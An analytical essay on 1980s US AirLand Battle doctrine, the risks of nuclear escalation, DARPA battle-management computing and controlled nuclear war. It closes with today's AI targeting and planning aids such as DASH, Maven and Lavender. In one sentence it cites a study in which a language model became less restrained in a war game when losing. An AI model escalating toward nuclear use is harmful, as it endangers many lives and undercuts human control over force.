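The doctrine's declared purpose in Europe was to defend NATO against a larger force. But the Army also called the offensive "the decisive form of war", and John Mearsheimer, a military analyst at Harvard, thought the doctrine came close to calling for pre-emptive strikes. It was aggressive in the sense relevant to the critics' argument, because it rewarded commanders for acting first, moving quickly and attacking deep behind enemy lines.

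Deep attack could also shorten the time between an error and the use of force. An army that strikes troops three days away has to act on a forecast of where they are going, whereas one that waits at the front finds out whether the enemy is attacking when he arrives. In a crisis, a wrong forecast may lead an army to start a war with an enemy who was only moving his forces. Once a war is under way, a mistaken conventional strike matters less, unless it leads one side to use nuclear weapons.

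### Did it blur the nuclear threshold?

The Army planned conventional, nuclear, chemical and electronic attacks together. Martha Wenger made a detailed case against this in January 1983 for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. She argued that earlier doctrine had reserved nuclear weapons for when conventional ones had failed, whereas the new manual listed them among the chief means of deep battle. The Army thought them particularly effective against distant troops because the explosions would endanger fewer of its own soldiers. It also recommended sending small forces with nuclear weapons to places that a larger conventional force might reach too late.

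Only the president could authorise nuclear weapons, but commanders in the field would plan when and how to use them. Divisions would draw up groups of nuclear targets, and their corps would combine these into its own plan. Representative Norman Dicks said the Army had repeatedly told members of Congress in a briefing that it would prefer to have the authority "up front", because the president's clearance might come too late. An Army spokesman confirmed that the Army wanted permission earlier in a battle, but doubted that it wanted it before the battle began.

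The Army replied that its new conventional weapons would be destructive enough to make nuclear war less likely. Some opponents of nuclear weapons agreed. Robert McNamara, who as defence secretary had rejected launch on warning, praised the new weapons because they could do what had previously required nuclear ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists also supported them. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander, hoped that a related NATO plan to attack follow-on forces would reduce the alliance's dependence on early nuclear use.

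Wenger thought the manual contradicted the Army's claim. Van Velzen (1986), in *What's AirLand Battle?*, also argued that nuclear weapons were an integral part of the doctrine. Skinner considered this partly a misunderstanding. He used "integrated battle" to mean a coordinated effort with a single goal, and complained that some people took it to mean the casual use of nuclear weapons. However, he conceded that the manual was "not specific on where the nuclear threshold lies", which officers who had to plan nuclear strikes in advance needed to know.

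Both sides could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO would lose half of all conventional wars with the Warsaw Pact and would then use nuclear weapons in 40% of those defeats, or 20% of all wars. Better conventional weapons that halved the number of defeats would reduce this to 10%. The critics worried about nuclear use that began in other ways, such as through confusion or because a commander's plan called for it early. If the new doctrine led to nuclear use in these ways in more than another 10% of wars, it would make nuclear war more likely overall.

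Confusion was a realistic danger because some missiles could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Soviet officers who detected a Lance missile in flight could not have told which it carried. Its nuclear warheads had yields of 1 to 100 kilotons, compared with 13 for the Hiroshima bomb, so waiting to find out could mean heavy losses.

The 1991 war against Iraq gave the Army's argument some support. American forces used many of the doctrine's ideas, struck deep behind the front and won quickly without nuclear weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the Warsaw Pact, so the war did not show what would have happened if either side had feared a nuclear attack or a major defeat.

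### Why deep attack needed computers

Commanders had 72 hours to plan a deep attack but only minutes to carry out each strike, because the targets moved. A column of tanks travelling at 20 km/h covers 10 km in half an hour. If a report takes that long to pass from a sensor to an officer and then to a missile crew, the missile may arrive 10 km from the column. Cutting the delay to three minutes reduces the error to 1 km, which a weapon with its own sensors might correct.

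Assault Breaker, a programme for hitting targets 100 to 200 km away, combined missiles with small guided munitions. Pentagon officials said such munitions would scan an area, decide whether an object was a real target and then attack it. A person would choose the area, but a computer program would make the final decision about what to hit.

Army officers themselves connected the doctrine with automation. A US Army manual from the period was meant to help officers who were "wrestling with the problem" of introducing automation into command and control. Its stated reason was that AirLand Battle required much better performance than before. In the title of a 1987 study, an infantry major asked whether automation would be the commander's key to victory in the AirLand Battle "or another source of friction", the military term for the accidents and delays that make simple things difficult in war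 (Pennypacker 1987).

Automation could also conflict with the Army's doctrine that junior officers should understand their commander's purpose and act on their own when orders did not arrive. Skinner reported that American planners thought Soviet officers were too closely controlled from above, so that their units would follow predictable plans even after circumstances had changed. A computer that gave headquarters a detailed picture of every unit might help junior officers act independently, but it might also tempt American generals to control them as closely as Soviet officers were controlled.

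### From reports to orders

A battle management program for this kind of fighting would follow much the same steps as the one DARPA planned for an aircraft carrier, from receiving reports to issuing orders. It would use rules to compare the reports with known patterns of movement on land. An invented example of such a rule is that if bridging equipment and artillery have both moved near a river, the enemy is probably preparing to cross. The program would then rank the targets and match weapons to them.

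In the early 1980s, RAND built TATR, a prototype program for the narrower task of helping Air Force officers plan attacks on enemy airfields. It used rules from experienced planners to rank the airfields, choose what to hit on each one and suggest weapons. An officer could change the plan and see the projected effects.

Programmed rules seemed workable for a war in Europe because American analysts thought they knew how Soviet forces would move. But the rules could fail if the Soviet Union changed its methods. The Army had published its doctrine, so Soviet planners knew that it intended to look for a second echelon and could try to disguise one. A program that relied on the expected pattern might then recommend attacking the wrong troops, which is the kind of brittleness critics feared.

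### What the Army and DARPA built

The Army's main attempt to automate its headquarters was the Maneuver Control System, which began reaching units in 1982. It showed commanders the position and condition of their units, a much less ambitious task than planning a battle. GAO later reported that the Army had ordered a new version of the software in 1988 and stopped work on it in 1993 because of delays, design flaws and rising costs.

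DARPA and the Army also started AirLand Battle Management, a project that applied expert systems to corps-level planning. It produced experimental planning aids, but nothing like an automated corps headquarters. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury 2020) uses the Strategic Computing programme to question whether small steps in machine intelligence justify such large budgets.

Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* also explains that some of the programme's original ambition was salesmanship. The failure to produce a machine that could manage a battle is therefore not a fair measure of everything the programme achieved.

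Sensing technology advanced faster than planning technology. *The Vast Potential of Tactical Technology*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lieutenant General Melvin Chubb, who commanded the Air Force's electronics division, as saying that the country was "on the verge" of real-time battle management. His main example was JSTARS, an aircraft that could track vehicles far behind the front by radar and send the data straight to the Army and Air Force. The Air Force sent two unfinished JSTARS aircraft to the Gulf in 1991. They successfully tracked Iraqi columns, and people then decided what to attack.

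Planning software succeeded in logistics. DART, a DARPA program first used during the same crisis, helped planners schedule the movement of troops and equipment. DARPA later claimed that DART had repaid all of its thirty years of investment in AI research. DARPA had reason to make such a claim because it needs money from Congress, but the success is plausible. Ships, cargoes and delivery dates are easy to define, and a planner who finds an impossible schedule can usually correct it before it leads to deaths.

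### Did the critics connect the doctrine with the computers?

Some critics pointed out in 1985 that the Pentagon justified Strategic Computing partly with "AirLand Battle 2000", a picture of future war in which scattered forces could attack from any direction with almost no warning. Soldiers and conventionally programmed weapons might react too slowly, so the Pentagon wanted machines that could assist or even replace experienced commanders. The critics also warned that a computer might mistake several unrelated military movements for a coordinated attack.

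Skinner explains that the Army's 1982 doctrine relied on equipment it already had, while AirLand Battle 2000 applied the same principles to technology expected by the end of the century. He thought that critics who complained about missing weapons and sensors had often confused the two. The distinction weakens the claim that the Army could not fight under its doctrine without intelligent machines, although the Army wanted more automation for both.

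Weizenbaum doubted that commanders in a fast battle would treat a computer's advice as only advice. He imagined a computer reporting that a missile would arrive in two minutes and suggesting which button to push. He thought the commander would follow the suggestion without hesitating.

Other critics treated the subjects separately. Van Velzen mentioned computers mainly as aids to guided munitions. The term AirLand Battle does not appear in any chapter title of *Computers in Battle*. Jacky (1989), who contributed to the book, recommended it on an online military forum as thoroughly researched, though "quite partisan".

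These writers argued separately that battle management programs could fail and that AirLand Battle could turn nuclear. One can infer, though they did not say so, that a program's mistake would be more likely to cause nuclear war under AirLand Battle than under a more patient doctrine. Wenger came close to saying this when she described Janus, a computer war game from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Its director said that officers who were out of position tended to use nuclear weapons to rescue the battle. He gave no figures, but his remark suggests that people playing a fast war game can behave much like the language model in Payne's study that became less restrained when it was losing.

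### Orders for a limited nuclear war

The countervailing strategy was a harder problem for C3 than assured destruction, the older idea that the United States would deter an attack by threatening to devastate the Soviet Union in return. Assured destruction needed only one order to reach enough of the surviving forces. Carter's Presidential Directive 59 instead called for a choice of nuclear attacks, including some on Soviet military forces and command posts. It also called for commanders to be able to design new plans during a war, using intelligence about what earlier strikes had achieved. William Odom was one of the directive's main authors.

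The Reagan administration went further in a secret Defense Guidance, the document in which Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told the armed services what to plan for. According to the *New York Times* in May 1982, American forces were to "prevail" even in a prolonged nuclear war and make the Soviet Union seek an early end to the fighting on terms favourable to the United States. They were also to attack the Soviet leadership and its communications. Weinberger replied to the resulting criticism that he did not believe a nuclear war was winnable, and that the Soviet Union had to know that it could not win either.

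Comparing the two doctrines shows how much more a limited war would require.

| | One retaliatory strike | Limited or prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Carry out a plan prepared in peacetime | Carry out new plans as the war changes |
| Messages | From leaders to forces | In both directions |
| Information | That a nuclear attack has taken place | What the enemy has fired, what it hit and what remains |
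| Duration | Until enough forces receive the order | Days, weeks or perhaps months |
| Contact with the enemy | None | Needed to agree on limits and stop |

The difference is also mathematical. Suppose a country has k independent ways to send a single order, and each has a chance p of surviving an attack. It needs only one of them:

**chance the order gets through = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

With ten links that each have a 50% chance of surviving, the order gets through 99.9% of the time. In a limited war, by contrast, leaders need several functions to work at once, such as assessing damage, planning, sending orders, receiving reports and talking to the enemy. They need all of them again after each exchange of nuclear strikes:

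**chance of keeping control = p^(functions × exchanges)**

If each of five functions works 95% of the time, the chance of keeping control is about 77% after one exchange and 28% after five. Each function would have to be 99% reliable for the chance after five exchanges to reach 78%. These numbers are invented and assume that failures are independent, though an enemy would try to destroy several functions at once. They show why a system that is good enough for one retaliatory strike could be inadequate for a controlled war.

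Computers would have a part in almost every function. They would identify explosions, estimate damage, keep track of the remaining weapons and calculate new flight paths. The surviving staff might be few and working from aircraft or vehicles with damaged communications, so they would have little chance to check the results.

In 1981 President Reagan gave C3 an unusually high priority in his plan to modernise the nuclear forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this was one reason for the rapid growth in military electronics that followed. Communications that survived an attack could serve different doctrines, since they would help a president either to fight for weeks or to wait before retaliating.

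### The leaders with whom a war would have to end

Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's former national security adviser, described a dilemma that planners had not resolved. The United States was moving towards controlled nuclear options, which presumed that it could communicate with the Soviet Union during a war. But decapitation was among the most efficient ways to fight such a war, and much easier than finding and destroying every Soviet missile. It would also kill or isolate the people who could agree to stop.

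Decapitation might stop the Soviets from using some of their weapons. If the surviving commanders had no authority to fire, the attack could save many lives. But if they had orders to retaliate when they lost contact with Moscow, perhaps nobody could cancel them. Perimeter's rockets could still broadcast an order to fire, but could not be used to negotiate a ceasefire.

Soviet leaders who feared a decapitation strike had reason to launch on warning or to authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. A plan intended to give the United States more control over a nuclear war could therefore weaken Soviet leaders' control over their own forces.

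Planners could have kept Moscow and the main communication links off the target list until late in a war. This would have left somebody to negotiate with, but only if American leaders could enforce the restriction on their own forces and Soviet leaders believed in it while warheads were exploding near other command posts. The Soviet Union would also have had to spare Washington.

### Could anyone control it?

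Charles Zraket argued in *Science* in 1984 that a president needed controlled options between surrender and an all-out attack. Zraket was a senior executive at MITRE, which designed command systems for the American military, so he was defending his own field. He said a command system that could survive and keep working would make deterrence more credible, reduce the pressure to act hastily and offer some chance of ending a nuclear war before it destroyed both countries.

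The Australian strategist Desmond Ball had already explained his doubts in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). He estimated that 50 to 100 warheads could destroy the main fixed US command posts or cut their links with the nuclear forces. Nuclear explosions would also disrupt radio signals and damage electronic equipment over large areas. Ball expected leaders to lose precise control early in a nuclear exchange. He also doubted that Soviet leaders shared the American idea of limited nuclear war, because their writings emphasised large attacks on military and political targets.

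Zraket could reply that the vulnerability Ball described was a reason to improve the system. This is a good reply to the engineering problem, since mobile command posts, extra radio links and protected electronics would have been harder to destroy. But better American equipment could not make Soviet leaders recognise a limited attack as limited or respond with restraint.

Their disagreement about planning for control is harder to settle. Leaders may be readier to start a nuclear war if they believe they can keep it small, but if they have no small options, they may use large ones when deterrence fails. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no evidence about which danger is greater. The technical case against relying on control is stronger, because a single failure on either side could make a limited war unlimited.

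### Waiting a day

Bruce Blair proposed a different use for durable communications. Under his policy of "no immediate second use", the United States would not retaliate for at least 24 hours after a nuclear attack. The president would have time to find out what had happened, consult advisers and contact the other government. If an attack warning was false, this would be obvious long before the 24 hours ended because there would be no explosions.

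The policy would make endurance the main requirement instead of speed. If each link in the earlier example had a 20% chance of surviving the first day, instead of 50%, at least one of ten independent links would still work 89% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 99% of the time. The forces would also have to survive, which favours submarines at sea over missiles in known silos. Computers would still be useful for assessing damage and choosing a response, but a fault that took an hour to correct would no longer matter much.

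Critics could object that the policy would give the enemy a day to continue the attack. Many American missiles and bombers would not survive, and the president might not either. An enemy might also hope that after a day of reflection the United States would decide not to retaliate. Blair considered the policy a long-term goal because the command system of the 1980s could not be relied on to last a day.

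The objection about lost weapons is weaker than it seems if the submarines are secure, since they alone could devastate any country. The objection about the command system is more serious, because a president who doubts that an order will get through later has a strong reason to send it now, whatever the official policy is. Durable communications are therefore essential to Blair's proposal, and building them would have made sense even to people who rejected the Defense Guidance.

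### AI planning aids today

Military planners still want faster decisions, and they now have software that can provide them. The US Air Force tested planning aids in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, teams of officers and software developers worked on simulated air battles. The programs proposed *courses of action*, or ways to deal with a problem such as a target that suddenly appears.

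Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that a program had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes. He added that the program's proposals were not necessarily all workable. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment, machines produced 30 times as many options as teams without them and made about as many errors as people did.

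The software did considerably better in the third experiment. The Air Force reported that machines were up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best program's proposals were workable and tactically sound. People typically took 19 minutes, and only 48% of their proposals met the same standard. These figures count against the 1980s view that computers could not give useful advice in a complicated battle. However, the Air Force ran the tests itself, and the 97% describes the best program in scenarios that people had prepared.

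A 90% reduction would cut 19 minutes to about two. A tank column moving at 20 km/h would travel roughly 0.6 km in that time instead of 6 km, which explains why a commander planning a deep attack would want the software. But an officer still has to choose among the proposals. Checking ten of them for two minutes each takes 20 minutes, which uses up all the time saved. The officer can keep the advantage only by checking fewer proposals or checking them less thoroughly.

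The number of decisions also matters. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines data from many sensors and helps staff select targets. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and found that about 20 people could do work comparable to that of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 3% of a program's proposals were bad, those 20 people would have to find 30 bad ones among 1,000 every hour.

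Users in combat have given similar reasons for adopting these systems. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Her staff had more targets to look for after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 was followed by fighting across the region. People checked the software's findings. Planning again lagged behind sensing. Central Command had also tried a program that recommended weapons and the order of attack, but it frequently did worse than people.

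Israeli officers have described even greater pressure for speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas an AI system could produce 100 in a day. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One anonymous source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the source's account is accurate, a person approved every strike but had almost no time to judge whether it was justified.

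With these systems, as in the 1980s, military planners measure success largely by how quickly they can find and attack targets, and they give the same reason, that the enemy may move or act first. The DASH experiments improved on this by also measuring whether the proposals were sound. The published results contain much less information about how often officers reject a bad proposal when they are tired or in a hurry.

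AI might eventually help with the rapid replanning that Presidential Directive 59 called for. A program could assess damage and propose a new set of nuclear targets in minutes, which the expert systems of the 1980s could not have done. But faster planning would not keep communications working or preserve an enemy leadership able to agree to a ceasefire. It could make a limited nuclear war look more manageable without answering Ball's and Scowcroft's main objections.
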